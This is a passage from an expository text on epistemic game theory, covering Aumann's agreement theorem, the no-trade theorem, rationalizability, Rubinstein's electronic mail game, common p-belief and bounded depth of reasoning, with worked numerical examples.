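Suppose the true state is 1. Ann cannot rule out state 2, but Bob's posterior is 1/3 at both states, so she knows it. Bob knows Ann's posterior because it is 1/2 at every state. They can still disagree because Bob's posterior is not common knowledge. He cannot rule out state 3. At state 3, Ann could not rule out state 4, where his posterior would be 1.

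Now suppose Bob announces that his posterior is 1/3. Ann already knew this, just as the muddy children already knew that someone was muddy, but the announcement eliminates state 4. At state 3, Ann would now know the state, and her posterior would fall to 0. When she says that her posterior is still 1/2, Bob can rule out state 3, and his own posterior rises to 1/2.

Aumann concluded that players who keep exchanging posteriors will revise them until they are equal. He imagined two people who toss the same coin and start out thinking every bias equally likely. If Ann sees three heads and a tail, her probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If Bob sees one head and three tails, his is 1/3. They would have these same posteriors if Ann had seen a single head and Bob a single tail. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to their own tosses, so one exchange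 may not make their posteriors equal.

Players can agree without having pooled their information. In the previous section's example with red and black cards, it is common knowledge that both players think the "same" and "different" states equally likely. The players learn nothing from announcing these probabilities, although seeing both cards would tell them which state holds. If the posteriors are only nearly common knowledge, they can differ slightly, as the next section explains.

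### What the theorem takes for granted

People do disagree in public, and Morris used this to argue against common priors. Aumann thought such evidence inconclusive, because even people who respect each other's judgement may suspect each other of systematic errors in working out probabilities.

Lederman gives another answer in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Aumann's proof uses one prior for every state, so it assumes that the players have common knowledge of which prior they share. Lederman's example has six states. Ann gives each of them prior probability 1/6, and she cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, or 5 from 6. She therefore gives the event {2, 4, 6} probability 1/2 at every state. Bob knows only whether the state is at most 3. If it is, he has the same prior as Ann, and his posterior for the event is 1/3. If the state is above 3, his prior gives state 5 probability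 4/9 and every other state 1/9, so his posterior is (2/9)/(6/9), also 1/3.

It is thus common knowledge that Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. At state 1 they share a prior and both know that they do, but this is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out state 3, and at state 3 Ann could not rule out state 4, where their priors differ. Scientists with similar training who still disagree after years of argument might be in the same position.

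Aumann's proof also uses partitions, which imply negative introspection, the principle that players who do not know something know that they do not know it. Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that the theorem holds without this principle, as long as whatever players know is true and they know that they know it.

The careless Ann of an earlier section shows why. The states she cannot rule out are {w1} with the letter and {w1, w2, w3} without it. These sets overlap, so we cannot add up their probabilities as in Aumann's proof. But if her posterior for some event is a in both cases, the event must also have probability a given {w2, w3}, because removing a part with the same proportion as the whole leaves the proportion unchanged. Since {w1} and {w2, w3} form a partition, the original proof applies to them. Whenever truth and positive introspection hold, we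 can separate the overlapping sets in this way, starting with the smallest. For infinitely many states, Samet also assumes that everything a player knows at a state follows from finitely many things she knows there.

Samet could even drop the truth principle, as long as the players always think some state possible and the prior gives probability 0 to states in which someone is sure of a falsehood. He thought negative introspection was the hardest principle to accept for players with limited minds. "I do not know that p" is at least as complex as p, so a player who can only grasp sentences up to some level of complexity does not know any sentence beyond that level and cannot know that she does not know it.

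Positive introspection matters more, since Lederman notes that players without it can agree to disagree. For example, suppose three states are equally likely and Bob has no information. Ann can rule out only state 3 at state 1, and only state 1 at states 2 and 3. In every state, she gives state 2 probability 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3, so these probabilities are common knowledge. At state 1 she knows that the state is not 3, but she does not know that she knows this, because she cannot rule out state 2, where she would not know it. Anyone who accepts Williamson's objection to positive introspection therefore has reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real people.

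Positive introspection is not strictly necessary, however. Geanakoplos (2021) replaced it with a weaker condition in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, which he wrote in 1989. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives a counterexample to his version and proposes a corrected one.

### Why private information gives no reason to trade

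Suppose a grain trader receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether the trader should use it to speculate. Their *no-trade theorem* has three assumptions:

- The traders are *risk-averse*, meaning that they never prefer a gamble to receiving its average for certain.
- Before the private information arrives, they have already traded until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Economists call such an allocation *Pareto-optimal*.
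- They agree on how likely each piece of information would be in each state of nature. They may still disagree on how likely the states of nature are.

If it is then common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, every trader must be indifferent between that trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

To see why, suppose that a trade is commonly known to be acceptable and that one trader strictly gains from it. Before the information arrived, the traders could have agreed to make this trade if the commonly known event occurred and to do nothing otherwise. Nobody would have expected to lose, and one of them would have expected to gain. Because they interpret the information in the same way, they could have replaced this agreement with one that depended only on the harvest and was at least as good for everyone, so the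 original allocation was not Pareto-optimal.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet, which we can tell as a story about Ann and Bob. Bob pays Ann 1 if the project is good, and Ann pays Bob 1 if it is bad. One of five signals occurs, and each player learns something about which:

| Signal | Probability with a good project | Probability with a bad project | Ann cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out |
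|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4, 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann thinks the project is good with probability 0.20/0.30 = 2/3, and Bob thinks it is bad with probability 2/3, so both want to bet. If the signal were 4, Bob would think the project is bad with probability 0.25/0.45 = 5/9 and would still want to bet. Ann therefore learns nothing from his acceptance if she reasons only one step ahead.

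If she reasons further, she reaches a different conclusion. At signal 1 Bob knows the signal, thinks the project is probably good, and refuses. If Ann cannot tell signal 1 from signal 2, she could infer from his acceptance that the signal is 2, where the project is probably bad, so she should refuse. In the same way, Ann refuses at signal 5, so Bob should refuse when he cannot tell 4 from 5. At signal 3, Ann can therefore infer that Bob will accept only if the signal is 3, not 4. The project is as likely to be good as bad at signal 3, so she expects no gain from accepting, and she refuses if she dislikes risk at all.

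When a trader's only motive is to profit from private information, anyone willing to take the other side gives the trader a reason to reconsider. Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who would not join a club that was willing to admit him. If the market reopens, prices can still move to reflect what the traders have learned, even though nobody trades. Other economists had argued that a trader who is small relative to the market could profit from private information without moving prices much. Milgrom and Stokey replied that when traders are fully rational, any attempt to do so reveals the information and changes the price.

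Real speculation must therefore depend on something the theorem excludes. Traders may need insurance, interpret the same news differently, or lack common knowledge of each other's rationality. A later section considers traders who are aware of different possibilities.

Players who make errors in processing information may bet even when they cannot agree to disagree. Geanakoplos describes people who remember good news and forget bad news. Suppose there are two reports on a project, at least one of them favourable. Both are favourable with probability 3/7, and only the first or only the second is favourable with probability 2/7 each. Ann remembers the favourable reports, forgets any unfavourable one, and does not notice the gap in her memory. A bet pays her 1 if both reports are favourable and costs her 1 otherwise.

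If Ann remembers both reports, she is sure of winning. If she remembers one, she gives probability (3/7)/(5/7) = 3/5 to both being favourable and expects to gain 0.2. She always accepts, but loses 1/7 on average. Bob, who has seen neither report, expects to gain 1/7, and it is common knowledge that both want to bet. This is consistent with Samet's result because Ann's posterior is sometimes 1 and sometimes 3/5, so its exact value is not common knowledge. Geanakoplos proved that players do not speculate in equilibrium if their memory is also ordered, so that anyone who remembers a report remembers all the earlier ones.

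### Common belief in rationality

Common knowledge also limits what players do. A player is *rational* if her action maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs. Players have *common belief in rationality* if each gives probability 1 to the others being rational, gives probability 1 to the others doing the same, and so on. In the following game, Ann chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

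| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

- Bob gets more from M than from R whatever Ann does, so if he is rational he does not choose R.
- Ann would choose D only if she thought R likely enough. If she is certain that Bob is rational, she expects L or M and chooses U.
- Bob would choose L only if he thought D likely enough. If he is certain that Ann is rational and that she is certain of his rationality, he expects U and chooses M.

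D and L survive at first, because D is a best reply to R and L is a best reply to D. In the end only U and M remain, so they are the only rationalizable actions.

In any finite game, the actions that players can take under rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly the rationalizable ones. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) traces this result to work by Tan and Werlang and by Brandenburger and Dekel in the late 1980s. The result builds on rationalizability, which Bernheim and Pearce introduced in 1984.

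We can prove one direction round by round. Ann is rational, so her action is a best reply to some belief and survives the first round of removal. She is certain that Bob is rational, so she assigns probability 1 to the set of his actions that survived the first round, and her own action survives the second. The argument continues through every round.

For the other direction, we can build a type space in which each player has one type for every rationalizable action. Each such action is a best reply to some belief about the other player's rationalizable actions. We let its type play the action and hold the corresponding belief about the other player's types. Every type in this space is rational, so there is common belief in rationality.

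### Games with infinitely many actions

The result also holds in many games with infinitely many actions. Zoble gives a proof for compact sets of actions and continuous payoffs. This covers, for example, a game in which each player chooses a price between 0 and 100 and a small change in either price has only a small effect on profits. Arieli showed in 2010 that compactness is unnecessary if the payoffs are continuous and bounded. Zoble extends the result to some payoffs that jump, such as those in an auction, where the smallest increase in a bid can turn a loss into a win.

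In some infinite games no action is rationalizable. Suppose each player names a whole number and gets 1 if it is higher than the other player's and 0 otherwise. Naming 0 never wins, so it is eliminated in the first round. Naming 1 can beat only 0, so it is eliminated in the second, and eventually every number is eliminated. Common belief in rationality is therefore impossible in this game.

Lipman showed in 1994 that the removal of strategies may have to continue after infinitely many rounds. We can add red numbers to the game, each of which beats every ordinary number and every lower red number. The red 0 is removed only after all the ordinary numbers are gone, which takes infinitely many rounds.

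In infinite games, the proof can fail when the theorist chooses a belief for each action, because the chosen beliefs may not allow the other player to assign probabilities to combinations of actions and beliefs.

Zoble gives a game in which this is impossible. The *axiom of choice*, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that some sets of numbers between 0 and 1 are so irregular that the uniform distribution assigns them no probability, not even zero. Let A be such a set. In Zoble's game, an action in A is a best reply only to certainty that the other player will choose 1. Any other action between 0 and 1 is a best reply only to the uniform distribution. All these actions are rationalizable.

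Now suppose Ann chooses an action outside A, so her belief about Bob's action is uniform. If she were certain that he is rational, her probability that he is certain she will choose 1 would have to equal her probability that his action is in A. The second probability is undefined, so she cannot be certain that he is rational.

If the axiom of choice is true, the result therefore fails for some infinite games. Zoble also constructs a better-behaved counterexample, assuming the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. But an additional axiom, projective determinacy, implies that the result holds for a very broad class of bounded payoffs, including practically any that someone could write down.

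### When beliefs form a Nash equilibrium

Common belief in rationality determines play in the game with three columns but not in the investment game. Suppose it is common knowledge that the project is good. Investing and staying out are then both rationalizable, since each is the best reply when the other player does the same. Ann may invest because she is certain that Bob will invest, while Bob stays out because he is certain that Ann will stay out. Both are rational and there is common belief in rationality, but Ann loses 2 and their actions are not an equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality therefore neither selects an equilibrium nor guarantees that the players reach one.

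In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players must know for their actions to form a Nash equilibrium, where "know" means "give probability 1 to". They first observe that it is enough for each player to be rational, know his or her own payoffs and know what the others will do. The players do not need to know that the others are rational.

Usually players are unsure what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probabilities for the others' actions a *conjecture*. In a two-player game, if each player knows the other's payoffs, rationality and conjecture, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The mixed strategies in this equilibrium describe each player's uncertainty about the other's action, so nobody has to randomise.

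To prove this, take any action of Ann's that Bob thinks possible. He knows her conjecture and payoffs and knows that she is rational, so this action must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for every action of Bob's that Ann thinks possible, so each conjecture puts positive probability only on best replies to the other.

In the investment game with a good project, suppose Ann conjectures that Bob will invest with probability 0.8. If Bob knows this and knows that she is rational, he is certain that she will invest. If Ann knows that he is certain of this and that he is rational, she must be certain that he will invest, so her probability cannot be 0.8. The only probabilities that avoid this contradiction are 0, 2/3 and 1, which correspond to the game's three equilibria.

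With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are stronger:

- Everyone knows all the payoffs and knows that everyone is rational.
- The players have a common prior.
- Their conjectures are common knowledge.

If Ann and Bob share a common prior and their conjectures about what a third player will do are common knowledge, the agreement theorem implies that those conjectures are the same. Without these assumptions they might disagree, and then no single strategy for the third player would match both conjectures.

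Even if players agree on how likely each individual's choices are, they may disagree about how the others' choices are correlated. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a certain payoff of 2 or a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob each show heads with probability 1/2, independently, so the gamble pays 1.5 on average and Matt takes the 2.

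Suppose, though, that Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, while still giving each coin an even chance of showing heads. The gamble is now worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. Ann and Bob each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both expect Matt to gamble. Everyone is rational, and they agree about how each individual will play, but it is not an equilibrium for Ann and Bob each to show heads with probability 1/2 and for Matt to gamble.

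A common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures together prevent this. Ann knows which side of her coin she is showing, but her conjecture about Bob is common knowledge, so it cannot vary with that side. Under the common prior, the two coins must then be independent given what is common knowledge, and Matt must think that they match with probability 1/2. Aumann and Brandenburger show that the example is possible without a common prior. It is also possible with a common prior if the players know each other's conjectures, know that they know them, and so on up to any finite level, as long as the conjectures are not common knowledge.

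They use the example of a woman buying a car to show how someone might come to know another person's conjecture. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. He may not know that she knows this. That does not matter with two players, but with three it can prevent their conjectures from forming an equilibrium.

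## Near-common knowledge and limited depth of reasoning

Matt's gamble on the two coins showed that no finite number of levels is always as good as common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein found a game in which even a thousand levels don't help at all.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989), only one of two players learns which game they are playing, and computers pass the news on. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) gives a version with the payoffs of the investment game. The project is good with probability 1/2, and only Ann learns whether it is. If it is good, her computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. The network loses each message with a small probability e, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages their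 own computer has sent and decides whether to invest.

| Sent by Ann's computer | Sent by Bob's computer | Project | Probability | If e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | bad | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | good | e/2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | good | e(1 − e)/2 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1 | good | e(1 − e)²/2 | 0.0405 |
| … | … | good | … | … |

Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the network lost her message, which had probability e, or the message arrived and the network lost the confirmation, which had probability (1 − e)e. She therefore gives probability e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e) to her message having failed, which is always more than a half. The same calculation applies to either player at every later stage, and it leads to the following induction:

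1. If Ann has sent nothing, the project is bad and she stays out.
2. If Bob has sent nothing, he gives a good project probability e/(1 + e), which is 1/11 when e is 0.1. He stays out.
3. If Ann has sent one message, she gives probability 1/(2 − e) to Bob's having sent none, in which case he stays out. Her probability that he invests is below 1/2, and she needs 2/3, so she stays out.
4. If Bob has sent one message, he gives probability 1/(2 − e) to Ann's having sent only one, in which case she stays out. So he stays out too.

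The same reasoning applies to each further message, so staying out is the only rationalizable action for both players, whatever their screens show. If e is one in a million, the computers will exchange about a million messages on average when the project is good. Ann and Bob then each know that it is good, know that the other knows, and so on through hundreds of thousands of levels, but neither invests.

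The induction works only if the threshold is above 1/2. If a failed investment cost at most 1 − e instead of 2, there would be an equilibrium in which both players invest once each computer has sent a message.

The result also depends on the confirmations, and both players would be better off without them. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's never replies. If e = 0.1, Ann assigns probability 0.9 to the message arriving. If Bob invests when he receives it, her expected payoff from investing is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Once Bob has the message, he is certain that the project is good and that Ann will invest, so he invests too.

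Other ways of spreading the news also allow the players to invest. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs the two players symmetrically, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, given the payoffs. For instance, if the engineer writes to Ann and Bob separately and the post loses one letter in ten, a player who gets a letter believes with probability 0.9 that the other got one too. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and also when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

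### Coordinated attack

Rubinstein's game resembles an older problem about two generals on separate hilltops, who will win if they attack together and suffer disaster if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) credits Jim Gray with formalising the problem in 1978. It was the first distributed computing problem proved unsolvable.

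A solution would be a rule under which neither general ever attacks alone and neither attacks if no message arrives. Suppose such a rule has them attack after n messages arrive, but never after fewer. The sender of the nth message cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. The receiver must then attack without it too, since otherwise the sender would attack alone. So they would attack after n − 1 messages, which contradicts the assumption.

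Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the result in terms of common knowledge. They proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that whenever the generals attack under a correct rule, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* recounts a second theorem of theirs, that if every message might fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would be common knowledge without any messages, so the generals never attack.

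Gray's problem requires a guarantee, whereas Ann and Bob only maximise their expected payoffs. A single message with a 10 per cent failure rate is good enough for Ann, but it breaks the generals' rule because one of them would sometimes attack alone. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that computer scientists leave probabilities out because messages in real networks often fail through congestion, and the probability of that is hard to estimate.

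### Whether people ever have common knowledge

If common knowledge requires a channel that cannot fail, people may never have it. A more familiar doubt is that no mind can hold infinitely many pieces of knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, thinks this second doubt is weak, because he knows that there are not exactly 5 unicorns, not exactly 6, and so on for every larger number, without having to think of each one.

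His own argument concerns Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners in a game show. They see each other and a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast. The hosts replace it with a boat chosen at random, whose mast is 300 cm tall. If the new mast is taller than the old one and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses in any other case pays $100. That the new mast is taller than 100 cm seems as public as any fact could be.

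But people's eyes differ slightly. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him. After about 200 steps, the chain reaches a mast that looks no taller than 100 cm. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than the toy's. Williamson's argument about the mine relied on people's imperfect knowledge of their own impressions. Lederman's argument allows players to know their own impressions exactly, so it also applies to partition models.

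A critic can deny the premise about eyesight, for example by insisting that two people sometimes know that something looks exactly the same to both. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy 2025) accepts the premise but uses Lewis's account of common knowledge. On this account, Roman and Columba's shared view of the stage gives them common reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They can have this reason without having ruled out the opposite. Lederman's chain lists only possibilities that the players have not ruled out, and they have no reason to believe any of them. This explains how the fact can be public, but it does not restore theorems such as Aumann's, which assume a stronger notion of common knowledge.

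The game show also suggests that people can coordinate without common knowledge. Pressing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 100/1,100, or 1/11. Suppose both players press whenever the mast looks taller than 150 cm. A player who sees it as just over 150 cm thinks the other has about a 1/2 chance of pressing, which is well above 1/11. If the threshold were 2/3, as in the investment game, the same uncertainty would prevent coordination. Assume that all heights are about equally likely and that each player is as likely to see the mast as taller than the other does as to see it as shorter. If there were a lowest height at which either player would press, a player who saw the mast at that height would think the other had at most about a 1/2 chance of pressing, and so would not press. Therefore no such height exists, and nobody presses however tall the mast looks.

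Lederman's *Two Paradoxes* challenges the assumption that players commonly believe each other to be rational. He finds it absurd that a general who has sent a messenger through the enemy camp seventeen times should still not be ready to attack. In his model of the e-mail game, one type of Ann irrationally invests after sending a single message. Suppose each message is lost with probability 0.1, and Bob thinks that Ann is this type with probability 0.6 and that otherwise she invests only if she has sent two or more messages. When Bob has sent one message, his probability that Ann invests is 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or about 0.79, so he rationally invests. Other types who are rational and think Bob may reason this way can invest too. For any finite n, a larger model lets rational players be certain of each other's rationality to n levels and still invest after finitely many messages.

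### Common p-belief

Lederman weakens the players' beliefs about rationality, whereas Dov Monderer and Dov Samet had weakened common knowledge itself in 1989. A player *p-believes* an event if she gives it probability at least p. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end. A shorter definition uses *p-evident* events, which everyone p-believes whenever they occur. An event E is common p-belief at a state if some p-evident event F occurs there and everyone p-believes E whenever F occurs.

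Suppose Ann's computer sends one message without confirmation, and the message is lost with probability e = 0.1. The event "the project is good and Bob has the message" is then 0.9-evident, because whenever it occurs, Ann gives it probability 0.9 and Bob is certain of it. At every state in this event, it is therefore common 0.9-belief that the project is good.

Investing is possible in equilibrium if we can choose some of Ann's types and some of Bob's such that each chosen type gives probability at least 2/3 to the project being good and the other player's type also being chosen. If all the chosen types invest, investing is a best reply for each of them. Other types may then want to invest too, which makes investing more attractive for everyone else. We keep adding such types until no more want to join, and the result is an equilibrium. Conversely, the types that invest in any equilibrium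 form such a set. Oyama's *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015) states the general result that the equilibria of such a game correspond exactly to its p-evident events.

Common p-belief with p at least 2/3 is therefore enough if the players who invest are certain that the project is good, but it may not be if they are unsure. When both private reports are good and their accuracy is 0.8, it is common 0.68-belief that the project is good, because each player gives the other's report at least that chance of being good. But nobody invests, since each gives only 0.64, less than 2/3, to the project and the other's report both being good. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, compares common p-belief with a stricter version that requires probability p for the event and the other players' belief in it together. Common p-belief implies the stricter version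 with 2p − 1 in place of p. Common 5/6-belief in a good project is therefore enough for investing, since 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3.

In the e-mail game, a good project is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Suppose there were a p-evident event in which both players always p-believed that the project was good. It could not include the state with no messages, where Ann knows that the project is bad, so its earliest state in the order of the table has another state just before it. At that earliest state, one of the players cannot rule out the state before it and thinks that state more likely. This player gives the event probability below 1/2, so the event is not p-evident. Each extra message adds a level of knowledge, but the argument still applies because any such event has an earliest state.

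Oyama also gives Monderer and Samet's positive result about *strict* equilibria, in which each player would do worse by switching alone to another action. Suppose a game has such an equilibrium and, with prior probability close to 1, the players have common p-belief that they are playing this game, for p close to 1. Then there is an equilibrium in which they nearly always act as they would in the strict equilibrium if the game were common knowledge.

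Morris shows that the order in which we nest beliefs matters. An event is *iterated p-belief* if Ann p-believes it, p-believes that Bob p-believes it, p-believes that Bob p-believes that she p-believes it, and so on, and likewise for Bob. This condition is weaker than common p-belief. Morris's example has six equally likely states, and we can let the project be good in states 1, 2 and 3. Ann recognises 3 and 4 but cannot tell 1 from 2, or 5 from 6. Bob knows only whether the state is one of 1, 3 and 4.

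At state 3, it is iterated 2/3-belief that the project is good. Ann is certain that it is good, Bob gives this probability 2/3, and every longer chain of beliefs about beliefs also gives at least 2/3. But both players 2/3-believe that the project is good only at states 1 and 3. At state 1, Ann gives probability 1/2 to both players having this belief, because she cannot rule out state 2. So state 3 is the only state where both players 2/3-believe that they both have it, and Bob gives state 3 probability 1/3. It is therefore not common 2/3-belief that the project is good, and neither player can rationally invest.

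Common p-belief also gives an approximate version of the agreement theorem. Monderer and Samet proved that if players with a common prior have posteriors that are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved the bound to 1 − p.

The proof uses the p-evident event that makes the posteriors common p-belief. Let A be the set of states where Ann p-believes this event, and B the set where Bob does. Ann's posterior is constant on A, and Bob's is constant on B. At least a share p of A's probability lies in B, and at least a share p of B's lies in A. If x is the probability of the disputed event conditional on the overlap of A and B, both posteriors lie between px and px + (1 − p), so they differ by at most 1 − p.

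Neeman's example attains this bound. For p = 0.9, let states 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Ann cannot tell 1 from 2, and Bob cannot tell 2 from 3. At state 2, Ann is certain that the state is 1 or 2, and Bob gives that event probability 0.9. Both give state 2 probability 0.9, so their posteriors of 1 and 0.9 are common 0.9-belief there.

### When two hierarchies of beliefs are close

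After a thousand messages, Ann's beliefs match, through many orders, those of someone with common knowledge that the project is good. The usual definition counts two hierarchies as close if their beliefs are nearly the same up to some high finite order, so Ann's hierarchy approaches common knowledge as the messages accumulate. But her behaviour does not approach that of a player with common knowledge, for whom investing is rationalizable. In the e-mail game, if Bob stays out at the count just below hers, Ann would lose at least 1/2 on average by investing, however small e is and however many messages the computers have sent.

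Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris therefore proposed in 2006 to judge closeness by behaviour. They call two types close if the types have nearly the same rationalizable actions in every finite game, where "nearly" allows for actions that fall slightly short of a best reply. The e-mail types do not approach common knowledge by this standard, since the loss of 1/2 never shrinks. But a theorist would need to know the whole hierarchy to tell whether two types are close.

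Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz (2007) proved that types that are close in the usual sense can behave very differently. They assumed that the possible payoffs are rich enough, meaning in the simplest case that for every action there is a state of nature in which it is best whatever the others do. Then, for any type with several rationalizable actions and any finite order, each of those actions is the only rationalizable one for some type with almost the same beliefs up to that order. It is also the only rationalizable action for all types close enough to this second type.

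Suppose we add to the investment game a state in which the project is *guaranteed*, so that anyone who invests gets 1 whatever the other player does. Let type 0 be certain that the project is guaranteed, type 1 be certain that it is good and that the other player is of type 0, type 2 be certain that it is good and that the other is of type 1, and so on. Type 0 invests, so type 1 invests, and so does every later type. In the earlier chain, which began with a type certain that the project is bad, every type stays out. Yet the thousandth type in either chain has the same first thousand orders of belief as someone with common knowledge that the project is good.

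This is a problem for theorists who want to select one equilibrium among several. If it is common knowledge that the project is good, a theorist might predict that both players invest because both prefer that equilibrium. But nobody can measure a player's beliefs exactly at infinitely many orders. At least one type that fits all the theorist's evidence can rationally only stay out, and the prediction is wrong for that type. Any principle that rules out a rationalizable action faces the same difficulty, so a prediction that is robust to small errors about beliefs cannot be sharper than rationalizability.

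Theorists had already used small doubts to select equilibria. In *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, Heifetz and Kets (2018) describe a 1993 example by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Two players each get θ if both invest. A player who invests alone gets θ − 1, and one who stays out gets 0. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both actions are rationalizable. Now suppose θ may also lie outside this range and each player sees it with a small error. By the same reasoning as with the sailboat, a player at the borderline between investing and staying out assigns probability 1/2 to the other player investing. The expected payoff from investing is then θ − 1/2, so the players invest if θ appears above 1/2 and stay out if it appears below. By Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, other equally small doubts would select the other action.

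The theorem depends on its assumptions. For example, if it is common knowledge that a guaranteed project is impossible, nothing in the investment game can force a type to invest. Heifetz and Kets report that later authors extended the result to games with several moves and to some games with less rich payoffs, but that the result does not hold under Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris's notion of closeness.

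### Players who stop at a finite level

Both chains assume that every player can follow them to the end. A player who thinks about what Bob believes, but not about what Bob believes she believes, has a *depth* of reasoning of 2. An ordinary type cannot describe her, because it determines an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, solves this by letting some types distinguish fewer possibilities than others. We can adapt her example by supposing that Ann and Bob each either have the money to invest or lack it, and that each has four types with the following beliefs:

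| Type | Certain that the other player |
|---|---|
| 1 | has the money and is of type 2 |
| 2 | has the money and is of type 3 |
| 3 | lacks the money and is of type 4 |
| 4 | lacks the money and is of type 1 |

Types 1 and 2 have the same first-order belief, as do types 3 and 4. A player of depth 2 can therefore assign a probability to "Bob is of type 1 or 2", but not to either type separately. If Ann is of type 1 and has depth 2, she is certain that Bob has the money and that he thinks she has it. She has no third-order belief, because that would require her to distinguish Bob's type 1 from his type 2. A player of depth 3 distinguishes the other player's types only by their beliefs up to the second order, and so on for higher depths. Kets proves that these type spaces can represent every hierarchy, finite or infinite.

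They have no universal space, however, meaning one that contains every other as a belief-closed set of types. The events a player of finite depth can reason about depend on which other types are in the space. Suppose that in a small space, everyone who is certain that a project is good also has common certainty of it. A player who can distinguish others only by their first-order beliefs can then identify those who have common certainty. In a larger space that also includes types with the same first-order belief but different higher-order beliefs, this player could not tell the two groups apart, and could not be certain that the other player belonged to the small space. Kets concludes that studying rationalizable behaviour in all situations requires considering all type spaces.

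*All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012) presents an alternative framework that does have a universal space. A type of finite depth k has beliefs only about types of lower depth, down to a naive type with no beliefs, while a type of infinite depth may have beliefs about types of every depth. This space contains the standard universal space as the part where everyone commonly believes that everyone reasons without limit. The framework is less general than Kets's but closer to the models that experimenters use.

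Heifetz and Kets (2018) use this framework to show that small doubts about others' reasoning can undo the fragility that Weinstein and Yildiz found. A player of depth 1 thinks about the project but treats the other player's choice as unpredictable. If she gives probability above 2/3 to the project being good, both actions are rationalizable for her, since she may expect Bob to invest or to stay out. The same is true of a depth-2 player who gives probability above 2/3 to the project being good and the other player being such a depth-1 player. The chain can continue to players of infinite depth who are certain that the other has infinite depth, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on for any finite number of levels, with a naive player appearing only beyond those levels. At every step, both actions are also rationalizable for types with sufficiently similar beliefs.

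For a class of models of this kind, Heifetz and Kets prove that every strict Bayesian equilibrium is robust. A theorist may then use a further principle to choose between the equilibria, and needs one to make a sharp prediction. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends their result on Carlsson and van Damme's example to cases where a player of finite depth is only an "extremely remote rumor". Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem still applies to a player who has common knowledge of a good project, since the types in both of the earlier chains remain close to hers. Heifetz and Kets also show that both actions are robustly rationalizable for some types close to hers.

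### How deeply people reason in experiments

It is difficult to infer from people's choices how far they reason, because a single choice may fit many beliefs. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoided much of this difficulty by using *ring games*. In a four-player ring, each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, except that player 4's depends on his own and player 1's. Player 4 has an action that is best whatever player 1 does.

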